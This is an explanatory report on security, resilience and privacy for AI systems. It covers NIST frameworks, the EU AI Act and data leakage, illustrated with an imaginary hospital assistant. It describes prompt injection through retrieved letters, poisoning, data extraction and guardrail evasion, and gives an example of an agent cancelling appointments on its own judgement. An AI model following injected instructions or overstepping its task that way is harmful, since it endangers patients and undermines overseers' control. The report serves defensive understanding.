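# Privacy-Enhanced, Resilient and Secure AI Systems: What the Properties Mean and How They Fail

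## What secure, resilient and privacy-enhanced mean for an AI system

Regulators, standards bodies and buyers commonly expect an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be secure, resilient and privacy-enhanced. Roughly, a secure system stops unauthorized people from reading, changing or blocking it. A resilient system copes with trouble and recovers from it, and a privacy-enhanced system limits what anyone can learn from it about the people whose data it uses. A common reference for all three properties is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards.

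The definitions are in sections 3.3 and 3.6 of the framework, which NIST reprints in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The framework lists "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other five are valid and reliable; safe; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; and fair. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

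### Security, resilience and robustness

NIST calls an AI system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. These are the three classic goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the data, prompts and models. Integrity means that nobody has altered or steered the data, the model or its outputs without authorisation. Availability means that authorised users get timely and reliable service.

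A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes in its environment or use, whether or not an attacker caused them, and degrades "safely and gracefully" where it cannot carry on as before. A flood in a data centre tests resilience, and so does a sudden doubling of demand. NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after such an event, and describes security as including resilience along with ways to avoid, resist and respond to attacks. But if resilience covers floods and security is about attacks, part of resilience must lie outside security. It is probably more useful to think of security as defence against adversaries, starting before they get in, and of resilience as how the system copes once something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

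Robustness is a related property that NIST includes under "valid and reliable". A robust system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some its designers did not foresee. Suppose a laboratory changes the units on its blood tests. A robust AI system still reads the results correctly. A system that lacks this robustness can still be resilient if it detects the odd values, stops giving advice, hands the work back to staff and resumes once engineers have fixed the fault. Researchers who study attacks on AI often use "robustness" more narrowly to mean the ability to withstand an attacker, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues do in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

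### Why privacy is more than secrecy

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help protect human autonomy, identity and dignity. These cover freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's power to consent to disclosure or to control aspects of their identity, such as their bodies, data and reputations. NIST lists confidentiality as one privacy value, alongside anonymity and control.

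The wider definition matters because privacy can fail even when security holds. A hospital that trains a commercial product on its patients' records without asking them has taken away their control over those records, even if no outsider ever reads one. Privacy can also fail through inference, a risk that NIST singles out for AI. A system can identify a person, or work out something previously private, from data that looked harmless. For example, a list of prescriptions and appointment dates may be enough to suggest a diagnosis that the patient never disclosed. Security can also fail without affecting anyone's privacy, as when a thief steals a model trained only on weather measurements.

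NIST says organisations can support privacy with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let them use data while limiting what they reveal about people, and with simpler measures such as removing identifiers or publishing only totals. It warns that these techniques can reduce accuracy, particularly where data are sparse.

### How a model learns and how people use it

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text.

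Language model training usually happens in stages, often at different organisations. A developer first pre-trains a general-purpose "foundation model" on an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the internet. Another organisation can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection of text.

Here, inference means running a trained model on new inputs, not inferring facts about people. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this. Most users have only query access, which means they send inputs to a service and see its outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words, which gives an attacker more information.

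A language model's input, called the prompt, normally contains more than the user's question. The operator adds standing instructions, known as the system prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software also searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant ones into the prompt.

As an example, an imaginary hospital downloads a language model from an outside developer and fine-tunes it on ten years of discharge letters and clinical notes. It runs the resulting assistant on rented servers. Doctors and nurses use the assistant over the hospital's network to summarise charts and draft letters, and patients can ask it questions through a web portal. When a doctor asks about a patient, software retrieves that patient's chart and recent correspondence and adds them to the prompt.

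### What there is to protect

The hospital's assets are its training data, model weights, prompts and outputs, and the computing service that connects them. Each can fail in all three ways.

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider reads patient records, or works out whose records the hospital used | Someone inserts or edits records before fine-tuning | The hospital loses the records and cannot retrain |
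| Weights | A copy leaves the hospital's servers | Someone replaces or alters the file | The file is gone and no clean copy exists |
| Prompts, including retrieved charts | A stranger reads a doctor's question or the chart attached to it | A retrieved letter contains hidden instructions | The chart database does not respond |
| Outputs | A summary for one patient contains details of another | The assistant recommends what an attacker wants | The answer arrives too late to use |
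| Computing service | The owner of the rented servers reads their memory | Someone changes the software around the model | A flood of requests crowds out the staff |

Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has protected a database, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A person who can edit that data can change what the model does without touching any code. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that produced a wrong result, but no single weight in a model corresponds to a rule that a reviewer could read and remove.

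The outputs can also reveal the data. In an ordinary records system, a nurse sees only the charts that her account permits. Fine-tuning combines all the patients' records into one set of weights, which does not preserve those permissions. A nurse who is allowed to query the assistant may therefore receive part of a record that she is not allowed to see. Securing the database does not prevent this, and neither does encryption during training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods can keep data secret during training, but a person who queries the finished model may still be able to extract information about that data.

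Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved letter can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for names or addresses. Programmers can guard against SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as a single run of text.

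AI failures are also harder to investigate. Engineers usually try to reproduce an ordinary software fault. An AI system's failure may not be reproducible because the system may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which describes a May 2026 workshop.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on the statistical workings of AI. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Their taxonomy, which NIST published in March 2025, gives the field a common vocabulary. They treat predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each, they classify attacks by the stage of the system's life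 and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Three of the goals follow the classic scheme. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other users' access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. The third goal is "privacy compromise". Vassilev and colleagues, as is usual in their field, use this term both for leaks of personal data and for theft of a model's weights or design, which a traditional security engineer would call a loss of confidentiality.

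For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. A portal user who persuades the hospital's assistant to explain how to make a poison may not have stolen anything or blocked anyone, and the likely victim is a third party. The 2024 edition called this category "abuse". In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, lead author Apostol Vassilev explained that the new name covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards.

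The attacker's capabilities are what he or she can touch. For generative systems Vassilev and colleagues list four:

- Training data control is the power to insert or change some of the training examples.
- Query access is the power to send prompts and see the results.
- Resource control is the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use.
- Model control is the power to change the weights, either directly or through a service that lets customers fine-tune a model.

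The list for predictive systems has six entries. It repeats training data control, model control and query access, and adds control over the inputs at the time of use and over the source code. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through its ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. Black-box attacks are the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test defences against the worst case. A defence that works only while its design stays secret offers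 weak assurance.

The same technique can appear under several goals. For example, an instruction hidden in a document can make a language model leak data, give false answers or stop working. Applying the scheme to the hospital gives a list of people to worry about.

| Possible attacker | What he or she can do | What is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a portal account | Query the assistant | Training records, usage restrictions, the service itself |
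| A rival company with a portal account | Query the assistant in bulk | The model's functions, which the rival can try to copy |
| A curious employee | Query it while already knowing parts of some records | Records of patients whom the employee does not treat |
| The sender of a referral letter | Put text into a future prompt | Outputs and retrieved charts |
| A contractor who can edit old records | Change training data before fine-tuning | The assistant's later behaviour |
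| The supplier of the downloaded model, or someone who tampered with it | Change weights before the hospital receives them | The assistant's later behaviour |
| An employee of the server company, or a thief with stolen passwords | Reach the machines directly | Weights, prompts and the service |

The taxonomy does not cover the thief with stolen passwords. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to conventional cybersecurity, and they also exclude failures that involve no adversary. The hospital cannot ignore attacks on the platform, because a stolen password can expose the weights as thoroughly as a clever series of queries.

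### What the 2026 draft adds on agents

An agent is an AI system in which a model's output triggers actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and the results return to the model as new input. If the hospital let its assistant book scans and email patients, the assistant would become an agent. A malicious sentence in a referral letter could then trigger an action, whereas before it could only distort a summary. The March 2025 taxonomy included a short section on agents for the first time.

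On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them. The draft is still arranged by life-cycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge, and adds a separate index of attacks on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the categories are provisional. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI", but the term does not refer to a new class of technology. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use it in official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

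A taxonomy built around attackers doesn't cover every risk from AI agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a call for comments from January 2026, lists three sources of risk particular to agents. Hostile data can mislead the model, and the model itself may be unsound, for example because someone poisoned its training data. An agent may also take harmful actions without any adversary, because it pursues its task in a way that nobody intended. For example, an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might cancel appointments, which would harm the integrity and availability of the booking system even though nobody had broken in.

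NIST appears to be addressing that last problem partly through its incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The division seems sensible, since a system can pass every security test and still do damage.

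### Defences without proofs

Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They call many advances in defence "empirical and limited in nature", meaning that people adopt a measure because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it. There are exceptions, such as differential privacy, which places a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output. It protects against certain leaks about individuals but does not stop a malicious prompt.

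Without proofs, a good test result is also weaker evidence that a system is secure. If a filter stops all of a thousand known attacks, the hospital knows only that it stops those thousand. The attacker will choose the next attack, probably after studying the filter.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tried to show that the gap is permanent, at least for guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system may answer. He adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p is a valid proof of T. Vassilev's theorem is that every checker has some true statement T for which no p gives C(T, p) = 1.

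The proof takes T to be "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement must be true of some of them. If the checker could verify a proof of it, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and then output the prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. For large n it is much shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. This contradiction means that the checker can never verify such a proof.

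Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it, but the formal step in his argument does not prove this. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without settling that question. A filter that refused every prompt, for example, would stop every attack, though it would be useless to the hospital. His conclusion has better practical support, since human language offers endless ways to disguise a request, and he cites recent experiments in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

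His advice does not depend on the theorem. When NIST announced the paper's journal publication in June 2026, it described his approach as employing "red teams" to look for new attacks before real adversaries find them, continually updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than the attacker has. That threshold may be low for a bored visitor to the hospital's portal and much higher for a criminal group that expects a ransom.

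## What the frameworks and laws ask organisations to do

Security, resilience and privacy are too abstract for an inspector to check directly, so frameworks and laws turn each property into a duty, and the organisation produces evidence that it has met that duty. For example, if an assistant must be secure, the duty might be to test it against likely attacks. The evidence would be a dated report of those tests, including the ones the assistant failed.

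NIST's framework and most technical standards are voluntary, though a customer or an insurer can make them hard to avoid. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and organisations that break it can be fined.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance. Map involves describing a particular system, including its purpose, users and what could go wrong. Measure involves testing and monitoring the system, and Manage involves deciding what to do about the results. NIST breaks each function into categories and numbered subcategories, and most subcategories describe an outcome in a single sentence.

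An organisation may choose which subcategories to apply, and NIST warns against treating them as a checklist. It expects most users to start with Govern, then Map, and to return to all four functions throughout the system's life. For the imaginary hospital, Govern might mean that the board names an executive who is accountable for the assistant. Staff would then map the routes by which data enter and leave the assistant, test those routes, and fix, restrict or withdraw whatever fails.

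Four subcategories contain most of the guidance on security, resilience and privacy. Measure 2.7 states that security and resilience, "as identified in the map function", "are evaluated and documented". Measure 2.10 states that privacy risk "is examined and documented", with the same reference to Map. Both therefore depend on which risks the organisation identified under Map. If nobody at the hospital thought of a referral letter as a way to attack the assistant, the test plan will probably leave referral letters out, and the hospital could still produce a tidy file for Measure 2.7.

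The verbs in Measure 2.7 are also rather weak. They set no condition that the system must meet, so a hospital that tested its assistant, found it easy to attack and recorded this would have complied. By contrast, Measure 2.6, the subcategory for safety, requires an organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The organisation sets that tolerance itself, but a system can still fall short of it.

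Govern 6.2 calls for a contingency plan for failures or incidents involving outside data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. The hospital depends on a downloaded model and rented servers, so it would need a plan in case the developer announces that the model is faulty or the server company goes offline. The plan might include a clean copy of an earlier model, a second place to run it, and a way for doctors to write their own discharge letters for a week. The organisation decides which suppliers' systems are high-risk and should record that decision.

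Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people with assigned responsibility, to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Most of the difficulty is organisational. Someone on duty overnight needs the authority to stop the assistant, a rule for when to do so, and some assurance that the wards can carry on without it. With these in place, deactivation is one way for a system to degrade safely, which is part of NIST's definition of resilience. Incident response involves much more than deactivation, and ExecutiveGov describes the separate voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies have issued for developers of frontier models.

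### The revision and the draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST is revising the framework and could change any of this wording. It plans to update the Playbook, the framework's companion volume of suggested actions, once the revision is finished. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of those subjects appears in the four subcategories above. The instruction more obviously affects Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. NIST could still rewrite the security and privacy subcategories, so an organisation that builds its records around their numbers should expect to renumber them.

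NIST is also writing more specific guidance. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A profile selects and ranks the outcomes in a general framework for one kind of use.

The profile most relevant to security is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft written for NIST by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). It is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI risk framework. The Cybersecurity Framework is a widely used guide to protecting computer systems of every kind, with six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and 106 subcategories. The profile assumes that an organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme, and adds what is different about AI. Often the entry is only that standard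 cybersecurity practices apply.

The draft considers each subcategory from the point of view of three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, with their data, supply chains and supporting infrastructure.
- Defend is about using AI to protect the organisation, for example to sort through security alerts.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI themselves, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails or to search for weaknesses faster than a person could.

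Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each subcategory within each focus area: 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). The numbers are a suggested order of work. Megas and colleagues stress that the numbers do not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve, and that foundational does not mean low.

A subcategory's priority can differ between areas. The one on understanding and communicating which services an organisation depends on has priority 1 under Secure, because staff need to know which parts of the business rely on AI and what to do when the AI is wrong. It has priority 2 under Defend and 3 under Thwart. The subcategory on risk tolerance has priority 2 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, since new kinds of attack may force an organisation to reconsider how much risk it can bear. The first subcategory is more pressing for the hospital, because the people planning for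 an outage ought to know if the pharmacy has begun to rely on the assistant's medication summaries.

Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field and expert opinion. An organisation can move any priority up or down to suit its environment and risk tolerance. The profile is therefore useful for prompting discussion and dividing a budget, but much less useful for scoring an organisation.

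NIST published this early draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers a January workshop on the draft. The themes it reports include the stability of the profile over time, the need for consistent terms, and ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the project's status as reviewing comments. The new name follows the executive order on "super intelligence" of 29 September 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

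A legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that even without becoming law, the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether an organisation took reasonable care. The profile is still a draft and no court ruling supports this prediction yet, but it is plausible because a judge deciding what "reasonable" means will look for a written standard. NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which tailor its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as adapting a generative model or running an agent. These should give auditors more specific things to check.

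### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out the Act's main security duty, which applies to high-risk AI systems. This legal category covers listed uses, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products, including some medical devices. A tool that only corrects the grammar of discharge letters would probably fall outside it.

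Article 15(5) begins with a general duty. High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The article then lists weaknesses specific to AI which those measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
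- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

For these, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. A filter alone would cover only prevention and perhaps detection, leaving the hospital with no way to respond once an attack had succeeded.

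The list does not name prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The general duty almost certainly covers it, since hiding an instruction in a referral letter is an attempt to alter the assistant's outputs. The list also omits interrupted service. The word "performance" in the general duty partly covers it, as does Article 15(4), which deals with errors and faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans.

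The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A hospital that buys a finished product is normally a "deployer", with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. The imaginary hospital fine-tuned its own assistant and runs it under its own name, so it would probably be the provider and could not simply shift the duty to the developer of the model it downloaded.

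These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. One reason the European Commission gave for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Once a standard is officially recognised under the Act, a provider that follows it has its system legally presumed to comply. Until then, providers largely have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may disagree.

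Article 55 is already in force and applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Developers must test their models, including against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, mainly to prevent theft, leaks and unauthorised release of the model. This protection does little for the hospital if its supplier has published the model's weights for anyone to download, because the hospital needs to know that its own copy is genuine.

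The duties under Article 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In August 2026 it sent requests for information about security practices. Such a request does not imply that the Commission has found a breach. The developer has to explain in writing what it does and why it considers that enough, and this process gives the word "adequate" its practical meaning. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a formal request or supplying misleading information.

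### Voluntary standards beside the law

Organisations that want more detail than the Act provides can turn to several standards. ETSI, a European standards body, has issued EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. It is based on the UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, so the two overlap heavily. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

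| Text | Legal force | What it covers | What an organisation can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 55 | Binding on providers within its scope | High-risk systems; general-purpose models with systemic risk | Technical documentation and answers to regulators |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Security of AI models and systems, from design to disposal | A record of how it meets each requirement |
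| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Thirteen security principles over the same life cycle | A similar record, usually its own assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and suppliers | A certificate from an outside auditor |

The UK code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for its recommendations. An organisation has to meet the "shall" requirements only to claim that it follows the code. But if the hospital writes EN 304 223 into its contract with the server company, the company must provide the measures in that standard whether or not any statute requires them.

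An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful evidence that an organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named people and regular reviews. It doesn't mean that anyone has tried to break into a particular product, and it may not show that the organisation is prepared for a supplier's failure. NIST's comparison of its own framework with ISO/IEC 42001 matches Govern 6.2, the subcategory on contingency plans for suppliers' failures, with two ISO controls, "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers". Both are relevant, but a hospital could plausibly have a contract that allocates every responsibility and still have nowhere else to run its assistant if the supplier fails. An auditor interested in resilience should therefore ask to see the contingency plan as well.

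EN 304 223 is closer to the subject of Article 15, and a provider that follows it will have done much of the technical work. But following it does not settle whether the provider complies with the Act, because the Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the Act.

### What the hospital would have to show

Under Measure 2.7, the hospital's evidence would be mainly a record of tests. In the Playbook, NIST suggests metrics such as the rate of anomalous events, system downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass" (how long attackers take to get past a protection). It recommends red-team exercises to find out how the system fails and whether it can return to normal afterwards, and suggests also using them to compare a product's actual performance with its claimed performance.

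The hospital might give three testers ordinary portal accounts and let them submit referral letters containing hidden instructions. The testers would try to obtain another patient's details, and the hospital would record the number of attempts, the successes and the time to the first success. In a separate test, engineers would disconnect the chart database during a quiet shift. The assistant would pass if it reported that it had no chart, and fail if it wrote a fluent summary of a patient whose record it never received. The file should name the model version, because results for last year's weights may not apply to this year's. It should also include the tests that went badly, what the hospital changed in response, and a repeat of the test after the change.

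Some of the Playbook's other suggestions concern evidence from outside the laboratory. The hospital would keep the results of security audits of its suppliers, and treat a supplier's refusal to provide security information as a warning sign. It would also check that information about attacks reaches other organisations with similar systems, because letters that worked against its model would presumably also work at a second hospital running the same downloaded model.

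Measure 2.10 calls for different documentation from Measure 2.7. NIST suggests that an organisation document how it collects, uses and discloses sensitive personal information, and specify who may see the training data, for how long and with what kind of access. It also suggests monitoring internal queries for patterns that single out individual records. For the hospital, that would mean describing the ten years of notes it used, listing the staff who could open them, and keeping logs that would reveal an employee asking repeatedly about one neighbour. NIST also recommends asking users and affected groups which privacy values matter to them. Minutes of a meeting with patients would be evidence for Measure 2.10 but of little use for Measure 2.7.

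The Playbook also proposes numerical measures, such as k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of identifying details in it, such as age, sex and postcode, belongs to at least k people. With k = 5, someone who knows those details about a patient can narrow the search to five rows at best. But if all five people have the same diagnosis, the searcher still learns it, so the Playbook also lists two stricter measures, l-diversity and t-closeness. All three measures apply to tables, whereas the hospital trained its assistant on letters and notes written in prose. A good value of k for the hospital's appointment statistics would not show whether the assistant can repeat a sentence from someone's psychiatric report. A serious examination of privacy risk would therefore include attempts to extract such sentences. It would also need to consider data-protection law, which applies whether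 or not the hospital follows NIST and has its own test of when data or a model counts as anonymous.

Now suppose the hospital is in the EU and lets the portal rank emergency patients by urgency. This use of the assistant is high-risk, so Article 15(5) will apply to it from December 2027. The Act requires technical documentation that describes the cybersecurity measures and includes test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Much of the file for Measure 2.7 could go into this documentation unchanged.

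The hospital would also have to connect that material to the attacks in the article. For data poisoning, it could show who was able to edit old records and how staff checked for suspicious changes before fine-tuning. For model poisoning, it could show where the downloaded weights came from and how it verified that nobody had altered them in transit. Tests with manipulated letters would provide evidence on adversarial inputs, and attempts to extract patients' notes would provide evidence on confidentiality. For each attack, the hospital would want some evidence of detection and response as well as prevention. It could leave out a measure that was not appropriate to its system but should be ready to explain why.

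Unlike Measure 2.7, the Act requires the system to be resilient, so an honest record of failure would not be enough. A signed report showing that any patient can push himself to the top of the emergency list would be evidence of a breach. For this kind of use, though, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself before putting the system into service, and an outside authority may not read the file until after a complaint or an accident.

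### Whether the frameworks should set thresholds

None of these texts sets a pass mark for security. NIST does not specify how long an assistant should withstand a red team, and Article 15(5) does not specify how many attacks may succeed. Critics see this as a basic weakness. Without a pass mark, two hospitals can run the same test, get the same poor result and both claim to follow the framework. The organisation that gains most from a launch also decides what counts as good enough, and buyers have no common scale for comparing products, despite extensive documentation.

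The usual view is that tolerable risk depends on the use. A mistake that is harmless in a tool that suggests lunch menus could kill someone in a tool that suggests drug doses. NIST asks each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and to base the amount of risk management on it (Govern 1.3). Where a regulator, profession or sector already has criteria for acceptable risk, NIST says organisations can follow those. Otherwise, they can develop their own response plans.

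A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of malicious prompts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A bored patient who tries five times has about a 0.5% chance of getting through. A criminal who automates a thousand attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The filter is therefore good enough against the patient but not against the criminal, even before considering what either would gain. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, so the 63% figure may well be too low.

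Time-to-bypass is also hard to standardise because it depends on who is testing. If a framework required every assistant to withstand a red team for forty hours, a developer could pass by hiring a mediocre team. Any threshold would have to specify the testers' skill, tools and access, and would need regular revision as attacks improved. A fixed number from 2023, when NIST published its framework, would probably be misleading by now.

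These are good arguments against setting one number for every AI system, but much weaker ones against setting a number for a particular system in a particular use. The hospital knows who uses its portal, what the charts contain and roughly what an outage costs. It could decide before testing that it will not open the portal if a specified team, working for a specified time, obtains any identifiable record. Deciding in advance matters because it is tempting to raise the risk tolerance after a disappointing result. NIST's Core already includes documented risk tolerances (Map 1.5), assessors who did not build the system (Measure 1.3) and executives who take responsibility for the decision (Govern 2.3). But NIST does not require organisations to combine these, and an organisation can select some and leave out the rest.

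Even a hospital that did all this would be setting a limit on risks that fall mainly on its patients. A company that risks only its own trade secrets can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but the case for an outside limit is stronger when other people bear the harm. A health regulator could set a limit for emergency triage without having to find one that also suits low-risk uses such as planning lunch menus. If regulators do not set limits, courts may end up setting them case by case, after someone has been hurt.

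## How personal and training data leak out of models

An intruder can copy personal data from wherever an organisation stores it, such as training files, databases and chat logs. Someone can also recover personal data from the model itself, because training can leave traces of it in the weights. Ordinary security measures can close a leak from storage, sometimes within hours, but a leak from the model is harder to close because deleting the original files does not change the weights.

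### Stored data and chat logs

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's services and details of its internal systems. The entries began on 6 January and Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January, so the logs covered less than four weeks.

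A visitor had full control of the database and could presumably have altered or deleted records as well as read them. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, but its account does not establish whether anyone else had found the database earlier. Wiz sells protection against this sort of mistake, so it has a commercial reason to stress what it calls "basic risks", but an intruder would not have needed any knowledge of machine learning to read those chats.

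The imaginary hospital's chat logs may be more sensitive than they look, because each logged prompt includes the retrieved charts as well as the doctor's question. A complete log is therefore a partial copy of the patient database, possibly with weaker access controls. The hospital needs some logs to investigate incidents, but it can limit who reads them and delete them after a fixed period. If it later fine-tunes the assistant on old conversations, their contents can also end up in the model's weights.

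### Retrieved documents and shared sessions

A running system can also give data to the wrong person without a break-in or any memorised text. Retrieval software often searches with its own account, which in a hospital may be able to open every chart. If the software does not check what the user is allowed to see, a nurse who asks about patients with similar symptoms could receive a summary of charts that her own account cannot open.

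Telling the model to keep the charts confidential is a weak safeguard, because their text is already in the prompt and an instruction hidden in a document might override the hospital's. Applying the nurse's permissions before the search is safer, because charts she isn't allowed to read then never enter the prompt.

Shared sessions cause a similar problem. A chatbot's server normally sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one, so it has to keep track of which conversation belongs to whom. If a fault attaches the wrong history, one patient's messages become part of another patient's prompt. Some services also save answers to common questions to reduce costs. Reusing an answer about visiting hours is harmless, but if the software matches only the wording of the question, a patient who asks "What did my last blood test show?" could receive the previous patient's result. The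 hospital can test for this by asking the same questions from two accounts. It also needs a rule against shared logins, since the next person at a ward computer may scroll up and read the previous user's conversation.

### Why models memorise

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece in some form, even if nobody manages to extract it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs.

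Memorisation follows from the training task. General knowledge of medicine helps a model predict that "food" follows "take with" in a discharge letter, but it doesn't help the model predict the patient's phone number. Training can reduce the error on those digits only by storing something about them in the weights.

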